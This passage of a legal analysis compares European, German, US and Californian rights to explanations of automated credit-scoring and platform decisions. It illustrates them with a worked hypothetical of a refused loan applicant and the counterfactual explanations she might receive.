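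The Federal Court rejected the Dresden court's view that it was irrelevant whether the scores had actually affected the man. It held that a score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract with them. Without such an effect, a person has no right to have the calculation explained.

The court then made that effect much easier to prove. Rejected customers can rarely see how a bank reached its decision, so they need only show that SCHUFA sent the bank a score and that an unfavourable decision followed at about that time. Courts must then presume that the decision rested largely on the score, and SCHUFA has to produce evidence to the contrary. SCHUFA cannot rebut the presumption just by pointing out that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how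 much weight the bank actually gave the score. Six higher regional courts, including those in Munich, Hamm and Stuttgart, had required more proof from claimants.

This may leave unexplained the "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA also gave to consumers. The man's was 20.22%. SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only to inform the consumer and never passes it on. If the Dresden court agrees, nobody has used the score against him and SCHUFA need not explain it, even though it may be the number that prompted him to ask.

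According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court found SCHUFA's 2023 letter inadequate because a list of data types with ratings between "++" and "–" does not show how the agency arrived at the ratings. When a score has counted against someone, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind the ratings and how it weights the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious discrepancies, such as widely differing scores for the same person. Following the CJEU, the court did not require the formula or every step of the calculation.

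The claimants also wanted to know the informative value of their scores, meaning how much a lender can learn about a person from a score. The Federal Court found no such right in the GDPR, because information about a model's scientific soundness goes beyond the right of access. It also considered the Dresden orders too vague to enforce where they referred to "informative value" and to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly".

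In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the judgments, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people can see how the algorithm weights their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it. She argues that this turns a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. Her objection is strong in the case of someone who wants to correct a mistake before applying for a mortgage. But the Federal Court's answer is hard to avoid as long as the right to information about the logic depends on Article 22.

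### Germany's new scoring rule

A German statute now asks for weights in so many words. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. It allows automated decisions that use certain scores about people, such as scores that predict how they will behave under a contract, provided that whoever produces the score meets its conditions. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report from April, obliges the producer of a score to tell the person on request:

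- which of her data and which criteria it used;
- how it weighted the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria that influence the score most strongly, relative to each other;
- the informative value of her particular score;
- which scores it produced and who received them.

The producer must keep this information for a year. The committee suggests conveying informative value through a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who do not, and a comparison of the person's score with those of other parts of the population. The statute thus grants what the Federal Court could not find in the GDPR. But it uses the same two expressions that the court found too vague for an order, so claimants will probably have to say more precisely what they want to know.

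Section 37a also bans certain inputs, including age, sex, address data and information about payments into and out of bank accounts. This gives people another reason to want a full list of the model's inputs. The Vienna expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind CK's score. If a German agency used a woman's sex to score her, a counterfactual about her income would be true but would not reveal the violation. Ana's lender might break the ban in Germany, because it is unclear whether years at an address count as address data.

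The statute may not resolve Hubrig's objection. Its duty to inform does not expressly depend on a refusal. However, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of the German data protection authorities, treats section 37a as an exception to the ban in Article 22 that applies directly only to automated decisions. If the courts agree, people who have not yet suffered a significant effect may again have no claim. The authorities also note that the exceptions for contracts and consent remain available. A lender that relies on either could argue that section 37a, including its duty to disclose weights, does not bind it.

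### Whether a counterfactual conveys the weights

Suppose Ana learns only that €1,050 more income would have been enough. If she also knows that she was 42 points short, she can work out that each additional €100 is worth 4 points (42 ÷ 10.5), but she learns nothing about the weight of the other three inputs.

The lender could give her more counterfactuals. Let G be the number of points she lacked, and let each w be the weight of one input, in points per €100 of income, per year at her address, per percentage point of credit use or per missed payment. Four counterfactuals then give four equations.

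| With this change, Ana would have just passed | What it implies |
|---|---|
| €1,050 more income | 10.5 × w(income) = G |
| 8.4 more years at her address | 8.4 × w(address) = G |
| Credit use lower by 42 percentage points | 42 × w(use) = G |
| No missed payment and €300 more income | w(missed) + 3 × w(income) = G |

A change of 10.5 units in income or 42 units in credit use would close the gap, so a unit of income must weigh four times as much as a unit of credit use. Solving all four equations gives weights for income, address, credit use and missed payments in the ratio 4 : 5 : 1 : 30. These are the weights in the lender's formula, and Ana could work them out without knowing her score or the threshold. In principle, a well-chosen set of counterfactuals can therefore show how a lender weights its inputs against each other.

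Hardly any customer would work this out, and the CJEU requires an explanation that people can understand. The method also fails for more complex models. In the earlier variant, the lender subtracts another 20 points when a missed payment coincides with credit use above 50%. Ana would then have 288 points, and to pass she would need either €1,550 more income, or €300 more income and no missed payment. From these two statements she would infer that a missed payment weighs as much as €1,250 of income. But the formula subtracts only 30 points for the missed payment itself, the equivalent of €750, and the rest of the difference is the extra deduction for combining it with high credit use.

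Stating the weights directly would be easier. The lender with the simple formula could tell Ana, "One missed payment counts as much as €750 of monthly income or six years at the same address." She could understand that without algebra and see that the payment is worth investigating. She would not learn from it how to get approved, so the lender should send the counterfactuals too.

A counterfactual alone would therefore almost certainly fail the standard that the Federal Court set for SCHUFA. Courts in other member states need not follow that standard, and the CJEU did not expressly require weights. But the German court derived its requirements from the same article and CJEU ruling, so other claimants will probably cite its decision.

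### Trade secrets

In 2014, under the law before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's score formula, the weighting of its elements and the way it forms comparison groups were trade secrets (Blasek, 2025). Austria went further by writing into its data protection act that people generally had no right of access where access would compromise a trade secret.

The CJEU found the Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR. A controller's interest in secrecy must be weighed against the person's rights, but member states cannot decide in advance that secrecy always prevails, and the weighing cannot justify refusing to tell the person anything. If a controller believes that part of the explanation is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must submit that part to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

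If Ana's lender regarded the 30-point deduction for a missed payment as secret, it would have to tell her everything that was not secret and let the authority or a judge see the rest, rather than simply leave missed payments out of its answer. The judge would ask whether the number is secret and commercially valuable, and whether Ana needs it to contest the refusal. The judge might order the lender to disclose the number, order it only to tell her that a missed payment weighs more than any other single item, or find it enough for her to know that the lender counted a missed payment. The lender would probably argue that competitors could collect many explanations and copy its model, but that argument is weaker for one number in one customer's file than for the whole formula.

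The Federal Court followed this approach in October 2026. It did not accept SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm, and held that even a trade secret is not absolutely protected. SCHUFA can still claim trade secrecy in Dresden, but it will have to say which information is secret and why.

Some critics nevertheless call *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a pyrrhic victory for the people it was meant to help. The CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation and let her verify her data, but it did not entitle her to the material she would need to check the company's account of how it used that data. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be worthless if controllers could give false information undetected, and its expert had drawn up his list for that reason. If Ana's lender tells her that her income was the deciding factor, she has to take its word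 or go to court.

If Ana goes to court, the judge may see the weights while she does not, which makes it hard for her to argue about them. The procedure is also slow. CK had a final judgment in her favour in 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna for a decision on what the company still had to disclose to her. Few people would persist for that long, and a company that knows this can send a thin explanation and wait.

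The ruling ended blanket secrecy in Austria, and German judges have since used it against SCHUFA's main defence, so "Pyrrhic" may be too harsh. But individuals will mostly benefit through authorities and consumer organisations that can bring test cases, and ordinary complaints will get far less attention. In its cost estimate for section 37a, the Bundestag committee expected about 20,000 people a year to contest decisions based on scores, and it assumed companies would spend 15 minutes on each.

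## What European AI, consumer credit and platform work law add

The GDPR gives Ana no right to know the logic behind her score if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision. Three newer EU laws apply to cases like this. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain systems. The Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps such as Uber.

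The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law. Until a state does, a borrower or driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a person has a right to an explanation only if a deployer based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the article refers to what she considers harmful, she probably does not have to prove the harm first.

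Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, university admission, public benefits, life and health insurance, and checking creditworthiness. Article 86 covers the listed uses except critical infrastructure. Rating tenants for private landlords is not on the list unless the rating amounts to a credit score.

The software must also be an AI system, and the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. If the lender's managers chose the whole formula themselves, including the 30-point deduction for a missed payment, Article 86 would not help Ana. It is less clear whether the software would count as an AI system if a statistician fitted the points to past repayment records, but a neural network certainly would.

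Providers, the companies that develop such systems, can declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. They must still register it in a public EU database, but according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an amendment this year removed their reasons for the declaration from the public entry. A job applicant who is told that Article 86 does not cover the employer's tool will therefore find it hard to check whether that is true. This exemption is not available for credit scoring, because credit scoring profiles people.

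"On the basis of" is a looser condition than the GDPR's "solely", but how much looser is uncertain. The preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. If courts read that word into the article, a lender whose officer gave the score little weight would not have to explain the decision under it. The wider reading, without "mainly", seems more likely because the article is the binding text, but a lender could cite the preamble to dispute a request.

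### The officer's part in the decision

Article 86 entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose the lender replies that Ana would have reached 350 points with a monthly income of €3,250. That is true of the software, but Ana still would not know whether the officer saw the score before or after reading the file, was free to disregard it, or would have approved her at 350.

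The officer may have refused because Ana's employer had announced redundancies, in which case a higher score might have changed nothing. Or the officer may often approve people with 308 points but have refused Ana because of the missed payment. Ana could then have got the loan by showing that the payment belonged to another customer, even though her score would still have been too low. In either case, the counterfactual accurately describes how the model works but is misleading about the officer's decision.

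More counterfactuals of the same kind would not solve this. The lender can rerun its software with a different income, but it cannot test the officer's judgment that way. If it asks her what would have changed her mind, even an honest answer is a guess. Notes she made at the time are better evidence, so the record a lender should keep to prove meaningful human review will also help it answer requests under Article 86.

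An adequate answer might read:

> Our software gave you 308 points, and we normally expect 350. A loan officer looked at the score and your bank statements and spoke to you by telephone. She was free to approve the loan. She refused mainly because your employer has announced redundancies, and partly because of your score. You would have reached 350 points with €1,050 more monthly income, but this would not have removed her concern about your job.

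The counterfactual is still useful here, as long as the letter makes clear that it concerns only the score.

The European consumer organisation BEUC asks for much more. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how it reached the outcome. It should also let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC relies on the CJEU's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that an explanation must enable people to exercise the rights that follow from it.

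That reasoning probably applies to the AI Act too, because the Act's preamble also describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. It supports telling Ana which data the lender used and what the officer did. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is harder to extend to the quality of the training data, which a lender that bought its software may know little about. BEUC itself calls for official guidelines, and for new legislation if they prove insufficient.

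Article 86 also sets no deadline for the answer, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month. When a deployer believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants the guidelines to require it to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time.

A lender that buys its software will depend on the provider for part of the answer. Article 13 of the Act requires providers to tell deployers how the system works and how to interpret its output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that communicate explanations of individual outputs, and argues that they could help providers meet this duty. Such a card could supply the part of Ana's letter about the 308 points, but the lender itself would have to add the officer's part.

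### When Article 86 takes effect

The AI Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the main rules on high-risk systems. The regulation did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has formally applied since August 2026. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

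Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission explained in its slides for member states, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Until then, Article 86 might be applicable, but nobody would be subject to it. The slides describe the Commission's original proposal, which had more flexible dates, but the final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds. Annex III depends on Article 6 for its effect, even though a claimant could argue that the annex itself names the systems. Ana probably cannot enforce Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

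She may have to wait much longer if the lender uses an older system. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to its "operators" only when the design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers, so on a literal reading the lender would be exempt from Article 86 too. According to the preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model came onto the market. A lender could therefore buy a scoring product in 2030 that a vendor first sold in 2027 and apparently owe no explanation under Article 86.

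A court might avoid this result by reading the provision narrowly. The preamble justifies the grace period by the time that providers need, and it mentions certification and conformity assessment, which have nothing to do with answering a rejected applicant. But the provision exempts these operators from the whole regulation, which makes that reading difficult. EDRi warns that the rule encourages providers to put their systems on the market before the deadline. It is also unclear whether a lender changes the "design" by retraining its model every year on new data. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but older private-sector systems have no final deadline.

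### Where another EU right comes first

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 never applies when a person can claim an explanation under the GDPR. But "only to the extent" could also mean that the GDPR covers the logic of the score and Article 86 covers whatever remains. The two readings hardly differ for a fully automated refusal, because the system made the decision itself, leaving little else for Article 86 to cover.

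Before the Act was adopted, the research programme AlgoSoc published an opinion piece arguing that the new right's added value was questionable if the GDPR already contains one, but that it could still be useful. The right is likely to be useful mainly where a human decides with the help of a listed system, for example when a recruiter reads a ranking of candidates or an official sees a risk score for a benefit claim.

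Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", which may leave a gap when the score comes from another company. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a credit agency's score. The bank makes the decision but arguably uses only the system's result, while the agency uses the system but does not decide on the loan. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, and it could do the same here. The gap matters less for borrowers because consumer credit law makes the lender responsible.

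### Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive

Under Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the duty arises when the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It therefore applies even if a diligent officer was also involved. All three versions of Ana's refusal qualify, including the one in which the officer called her. The right does not depend on a refusal, so a borrower who got the loan could also ask for an explanation.

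The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. The Austrian phone customer could not have used it, because its definition of credit excludes a continuing service that the customer pays for in instalments.

The consumer can request human intervention from the lender, which consists of an explanation, a chance to state her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision.

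Explaining the "effects on the decision" requires much the same information as explaining the system's "role" under the AI Act. If software alone refused Ana, the sentence about €3,250 gives part of that information, because reaching 350 points would have led to approval. If the officer decided, the lender must also explain how the officer took the score into account.

The counterfactual also covers part of the logic, but probably not enough. The word "logic" comes from the GDPR. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, regulators ask in their guidelines on automated decisions for the categories of data and why they are pertinent. Ana's counterfactual does not explain why the lender considers how long she has lived at her address.

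The GDPR's articles on access do not mention "risks", and the directive does not define the word in this provision. It could mean the risk of processing errors. On that reading, the lender should warn Ana that it matches payment records by name and can confuse two customers. A counterfactual is calculated from her recorded data without checking whether that data is correct, so it cannot convey such a warning.

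A full list of inputs would also let Ana check the assessment against the rest of Article 18. A lender must base it on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not take information from social networks or use specially protected data such as health records. The lender's formula counts Ana's income but not her rent or other expenses, and it is doubtful whether two years at an address is a financial circumstance. If the software refused her on the formula alone, the assessment may have been unlawful. She could notice this from a letter that lists all four inputs, but not from one that mentions only €1,050 of extra income.

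The review can lead to a different result without a lawsuit. Suppose Ana proves that the missed payment was not hers. Her score rises to 338, still below the threshold of 350, so a reviewer who only reran the software would refuse her again. But Article 18(8) requires a review of the decision as well as the assessment, and the lender, not the law, set that threshold. The reviewer may approve her if the whole file, including her expenses, indicates that she is likely to repay. He may not approve her out of sympathy, because the directive forbids lending unless repayment is likely.

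Ana has to ask for the explanation, because the rejection notice need not contain the reasons. The notice must tell her that the assessment was automated, that she can have a human assess it, and how to contest the decision. Many people will probably not go on to ask for the explanation. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *Los derechos del consumidor en los procesos de evaluación de solvencia*, calls the effectiveness of these safeguards questionable. One reason for some doubt is that the lender that refused the loan also explains and reviews the refusal. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, considers that the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. The GDPR is particularly important when the score comes from an outside agency, because it may let Ana ask that agency directly for an explanation.

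### How many states have the new credit rules

Member states had to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). On 1 October 2026, over ten months after the first deadline, the Commission formally called on Cyprus and 15 other states to complete their legislation, the Cyprus News Agency reported (Κωστάκη, 2026). These 16 states make up more than half of the EU's 27 members.

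Spain was one of them. The Commission gave it two months to comply, and the new guarantees for borrowers were not yet in force there in early October, according to the news site Qué! (*Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo*, 2026). Austria was ready in time. Its Consumer Credit Act 2026 applies the new rules from 20 November, according to a retail association's press release (*EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, APA-OTS, 2026).

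In Germany, the new scoring rule in section 37a applies to whoever produced the score, so it does not replace Article 18(8). A borrower whose bank used a SCHUFA score needs the German consumer credit provisions to demand an explanation and a review from the bank.

If Ana lives in a country without the necessary law, she should ask anyway. The GDPR still applies if software alone refused her, and a lender that operates across the EU may prefer one procedure everywhere.

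### Explanations for platform workers

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, in October 2024. It covers self-employed people as well as employees, except for some traders protected by an older EU regulation on online platforms. Under Article 11, a worker can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system took "or supported", if the system significantly affects people's work, for example by allocating jobs, setting pay or restricting accounts. The platform must give the explanation in plain language, orally or in writing, without undue delay.

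The platform must also provide a contact person who can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision with the worker. This person must have the competence, training and authority for the task, so a call-centre employee who can only read out the system's message would not qualify.

The platform must give written reasons, without being asked, for the most serious decisions, such as suspending or closing an account or refusing to pay for completed work. It must do so by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer compensation.

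The directive also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Under the GDPR alone, this requirement would have weakened workers' claims to an explanation, but the words "or supported" in Article 11 preserve the right. Uber argued in its defence that its staff had reviewed the drivers' files, but under Article 11 it would still have to explain a suspension, even if the review had been thorough.

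A hypothetical delivery platform suspends couriers who cancel more than 20% of their deliveries, and one courier has cancelled 15 out of 60, or 25%. The platform could tell him, "If you had cancelled 12 deliveries instead of 15, your account would still be active." He learns the limit and how far he exceeded it, which will help if he gets his account back. But he doesn't learn which 15 deliveries the platform counted. Perhaps he cancelled five because the restaurant was closed, which the platform's rules excuse. Without a list of the cancelled deliveries, he can't make that argument, and the contact person can't discuss the facts with him. Written reasons should therefore identify the deliveries and the rule, and mention the excuses that the human reviewer considered.

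A counterfactual is even less adequate when the platform accuses someone of fraud. "If the system had not detected a shared account, we would not have suspended you" only repeats the accusation. The driver needs to know what the system detected, and when, so that he can show he was the one driving.

Counterfactuals are better suited to pay and the allocation of jobs, where a worker often wants to know what to do differently. But a courier might have missed a delivery because another courier was closer, in which case no change in his own rating would have helped. Article 9 of the directive separately requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each. A worker thus has a right to something like the weights that credit customers had to go to court to get, though he can't learn from a general list what happened in his case.

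Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A driver's rights under it now depend on whether her country has done so, and many countries may be late, judging by what happened with the credit directive. Drivers can still bring GDPR claims like those that succeeded in Amsterdam.

### The four explanation rights compared

| Rule | When it applies | Who must explain | Required content | Start date | What a single counterfactual leaves out |
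|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller | Procedure and principles actually applied; which data the controller used | 25 May 2018 | Other inputs and their weights |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Deployer | The system's role in the procedure; main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027, with an exemption for many older systems | What the human did with the output |
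| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Lender | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | 20 November 2026, through national law | Risks of error; inputs that the lender should not have used or failed to consider |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that an automated system took or supported | Labour platform | The decision explained; written reasons for suspensions and similar measures | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | The facts that the platform holds against the worker |

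## Giving reasons for refusal under United States and Québec law

In the United States, Ana could demand reasons without first showing that the refusal was automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, whether the decision came from a model, a loan officer or both. The details are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B. Most of the practical guidance is in the official commentary on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance.

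Congress added the duty to give reasons mainly to discourage discrimination, since a lender that must explain a refusal finds it harder to refuse someone because of her sex or race. According to a Senate report on the 1976 amendment, the duty would also let applicants learn where their finances fell short and correct lenders that had acted on wrong information.

### When a notice is due and what it must contain

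A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If it refuses her, it can state its reasons in the letter or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. A customer is also entitled to reasons if the lender closes her account or turns down her request for a higher credit limit. The lender can't give an incomplete application as its reason if it had enough information to decide.

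Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal and to include the principal ones. The lender may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 308 and needed 350" would therefore not be enough by itself.

The reasons must also be the real ones. If a lender uses a scoring system, the CFPB requires it to name every principal reason and only factors that the system scored. A lender whose system penalises an old car must name "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how her car relates to repaying a loan. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

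The lender does not, however, have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ana's notice could list only "income, proportion of credit limit used, missed payments", with no values, weights or threshold.

The commentary also covers refusals that involve both a score and a loan officer. If the software refused Ana before the officer saw her file, the reasons must come from the score. If she had passed the scoring stage and the officer had refused her because her employer had announced redundancies, the lender would have to give that reason. Some lenders refer applicants with borderline scores to an officer, and if the officer refuses one of them, the notice must draw on both the score and the officer's assessment.

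### Key factors behind a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty if the lender relied on a credit agency's report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the report need only have contributed to the refusal. Employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports have the same duty.

A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It may list a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit is one of them. These factors explain the score and may be largely unrelated to the lender's reasons for refusal, so listing them does not satisfy the ECOA. Suppose an agency gave Ana a low score mainly because of her credit use, and the lender refused her mainly because of her income. The lender would have to disclose credit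 use as a key factor and income as a principal reason.

The FCRA notice must also identify the agency and tell Ana that she can get a free copy of her report within 60 days and dispute any errors. This could help her more than any explanation of the score. If the missed payment belongs to another customer, she can find it in the report even when the lender didn't list it as a reason.

### Comparing Ana's points with averages

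The commentary gives two example methods. One compares an applicant's points with the averages for applicants who narrowly passed, and the other compares them with the averages for all applicants. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either example.

Suppose Ana's lender compares her with everyone it approved. They average €3,000 in monthly income, 6 years at their address, 0.2 missed payments and 35% credit use. The table compares the result with those of the two methods in the commentary.

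| Input | Points Ana loses against narrow passers | Against all applicants | Against everyone approved | Her score if she matched the approved average on this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 12 | 28 | 32 | 340 |
| Credit limit used | 6 | 15 | 25 | 333 |
| Missed payments | 24 | 15 | 24 | 332 |
| Years at address | 10 | 15 | 20 | 328 |

Comparing the applicant with everyone approved puts income and credit use first. The lender would still have to show that this method gives results similar enough to those of one of the two methods in the commentary. It has a fair case for similarity to the comparison with all applicants, which also ranks income first, with the other inputs tied. The comparison with applicants who narrowly passed differs greatly, ranking the missed payment first and credit use last.

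If the lender gave only two reasons, its choice of comparison could determine whether Ana learned that the missed payment counted against her. Leaving it out would be risky for the lender, because the missed payment lowered her score by 24 points and her credit use lowered it by 25, and it is hard to see why only one of them should count as a principal reason. The lender could avoid the problem by listing all four inputs the model uses, but then Ana would not learn which mattered most in her case.

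### Whether a counterfactual names the principal reasons

The last column of the table shows that a principal reason need not be a counterfactual. Ana lost the most points on income, but she would still have been 10 points short with the average income of approved applicants. Without her missed payment, she would have scored 338 and still been refused. Matching the approved average on any one input would not have been enough, but matching it on any two would. The list of reasons correctly shows that several things counted against her, but she can't tell from it how much would have to change.

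A counterfactual also doesn't reliably give the principal reasons. The sentence about €1,050 more income happens to mention the input that ranks first when Ana is compared with everyone approved. But the lender could also truthfully write, "If you had lived at your address for 8.4 years longer, you would have been approved." That sentence mentions only the input on which Ana lost the fewest points. The missed payment can't appear in any counterfactual that changes only one input.

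A lender that sent Ana only the sentence about income would therefore probably violate Regulation B, because it would leave out her credit use and perhaps the missed payment. The lender may add the sentence to a complete list of reasons, which would make the letter more useful. Barocas and colleagues criticise both kinds of explanation for relying on hidden assumptions, so combining them does not solve every problem.

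### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

The comparison in the table is possible because Ana's lender awards separate points for each input. A neural network does not score inputs separately, so lenders that use one typically find the reasons with a feature attribution method such as SHAP. The commentary does not specify how similar the results must be to those of the methods it describes.

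Some models are so complex that lenders can't accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders using such models must still give specific reasons. In practice, a lender should not use a model to refuse credit if the lender can't explain the refusals. The circular also warned that attribution methods only approximate a model, and that a lender using such a method must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

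In September 2023 the CFPB issued another circular, 2023-03, about the sample notices in Regulation B, which contain checklists of common reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest item on the list if it is not the real reason. For example, if a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is probably not an adequate reason. The CFPB was concerned that some lenders' models use data that the checklists were not designed to cover. The circular, as printed in the Federal Register (2024), covers only the ECOA, not the separate duties under the FCRA.

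On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) records. The agency withdrew 66 other guidance documents at the same time. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that people cannot rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

The circular interpreted the ECOA and Regulation B, and withdrawing it changed neither, so lenders would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to give vague reasons. A lender that does not know why its model refused Ana can't accurately describe the factors the model scored, and the lender may be liable if it guesses. Still, borrowers have lost an official statement to cite in a dispute, and the withdrawal may mean that the federal regulator will be less interested in such cases.

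The main point of the 2023 circular would hold without it, because Appendix C of Regulation B already states that a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed" when that factor was not the real reason.

### Reasons that applicants cannot act on

An accurate list of reasons can fail to show an applicant how to get approved. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), Cheon, Ustun and colleagues studied the common practice of choosing reasons with attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. Using lending data, they found that these methods can list inputs that would not get the applicant approved if changed. The methods also produce reasons for people who could not get approved whatever they did.

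The researchers propose ranking inputs by responsiveness instead. An input's responsiveness score is the probability that the person would get the result she wants by changing that input. To calculate it, one lists the values the input could realistically take, runs the model on each, and finds the share that leads to approval:

Responsiveness of an input = reachable values that lead to approval ÷ all reachable values

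Suppose Ana could raise her monthly income by up to €1,500 over the next year, in steps of €50. That gives 30 possible incomes, and the 10 at or above €3,250 would get her approved, so income has a responsiveness of 33%. She could reduce her credit use from 60% to any whole percentage from 0 to 59, and 19 of those 60 values (0 to 18) would be low enough, so credit use has a responsiveness of 32%. Another year at her address adds only 5 points, so its responsiveness is zero. The missed payment also has a responsiveness of zero, even if it becomes too old to count. A notice that listed all four inputs would include two that she could not use to get approved.

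These figures depend on what we assume Ana can do. If she could raise her income by only €1,000, the responsiveness of income would fall to zero. Changing one input at a time can also make her prospects look worse than they are. After a year at the same address, with the missed payment no longer counted, Ana would have 343 points. She would then need only €175 more income, or credit use of 53%. Waiting would get her most of what she needs, even though neither of the inputs that improve with time has a positive responsiveness score.

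A lender could not replace its principal reasons with the most responsive ones. In Ana's case, that would remove the missed payment from the notice, but Regulation B requires the notice to include it if it was a principal reason. Removing it would also make the refusal harder to contest, because people can rarely change their payment history but can point out that a missed payment isn't theirs. Responsiveness is a good test of whether a letter helps someone apply again, so a lender could use it to choose which counterfactuals to add to the required reasons.

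### California's rules from January 2027

California and Colorado are introducing rules that extend beyond credit. Businesses in California that use software to make significant decisions must comply with the state's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

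*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover decisions on finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply only when a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The loan officer who spent a minute on each file, looking only at the score and its inputs, would probably not count as involved. The officer who read Ana's bank statements and telephoned her would, so the rules would not apply to that decision.

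A person can ask a business what its system is for, how the system processed her information, what the outcome was, and how the business used the output. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the explanation of how the system processed her information includes the parameters and her specific output. Ana's counterfactual about income leaves out her 308 points and the deduction for a missed payment, so it would not be a full answer. With some exceptions, the business must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

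The rules generally exempt small businesses, and they won't help many refused borrowers. They are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what people put in a loan application. The rules will probably matter more to tenants and employees.

### Colorado's replacement law

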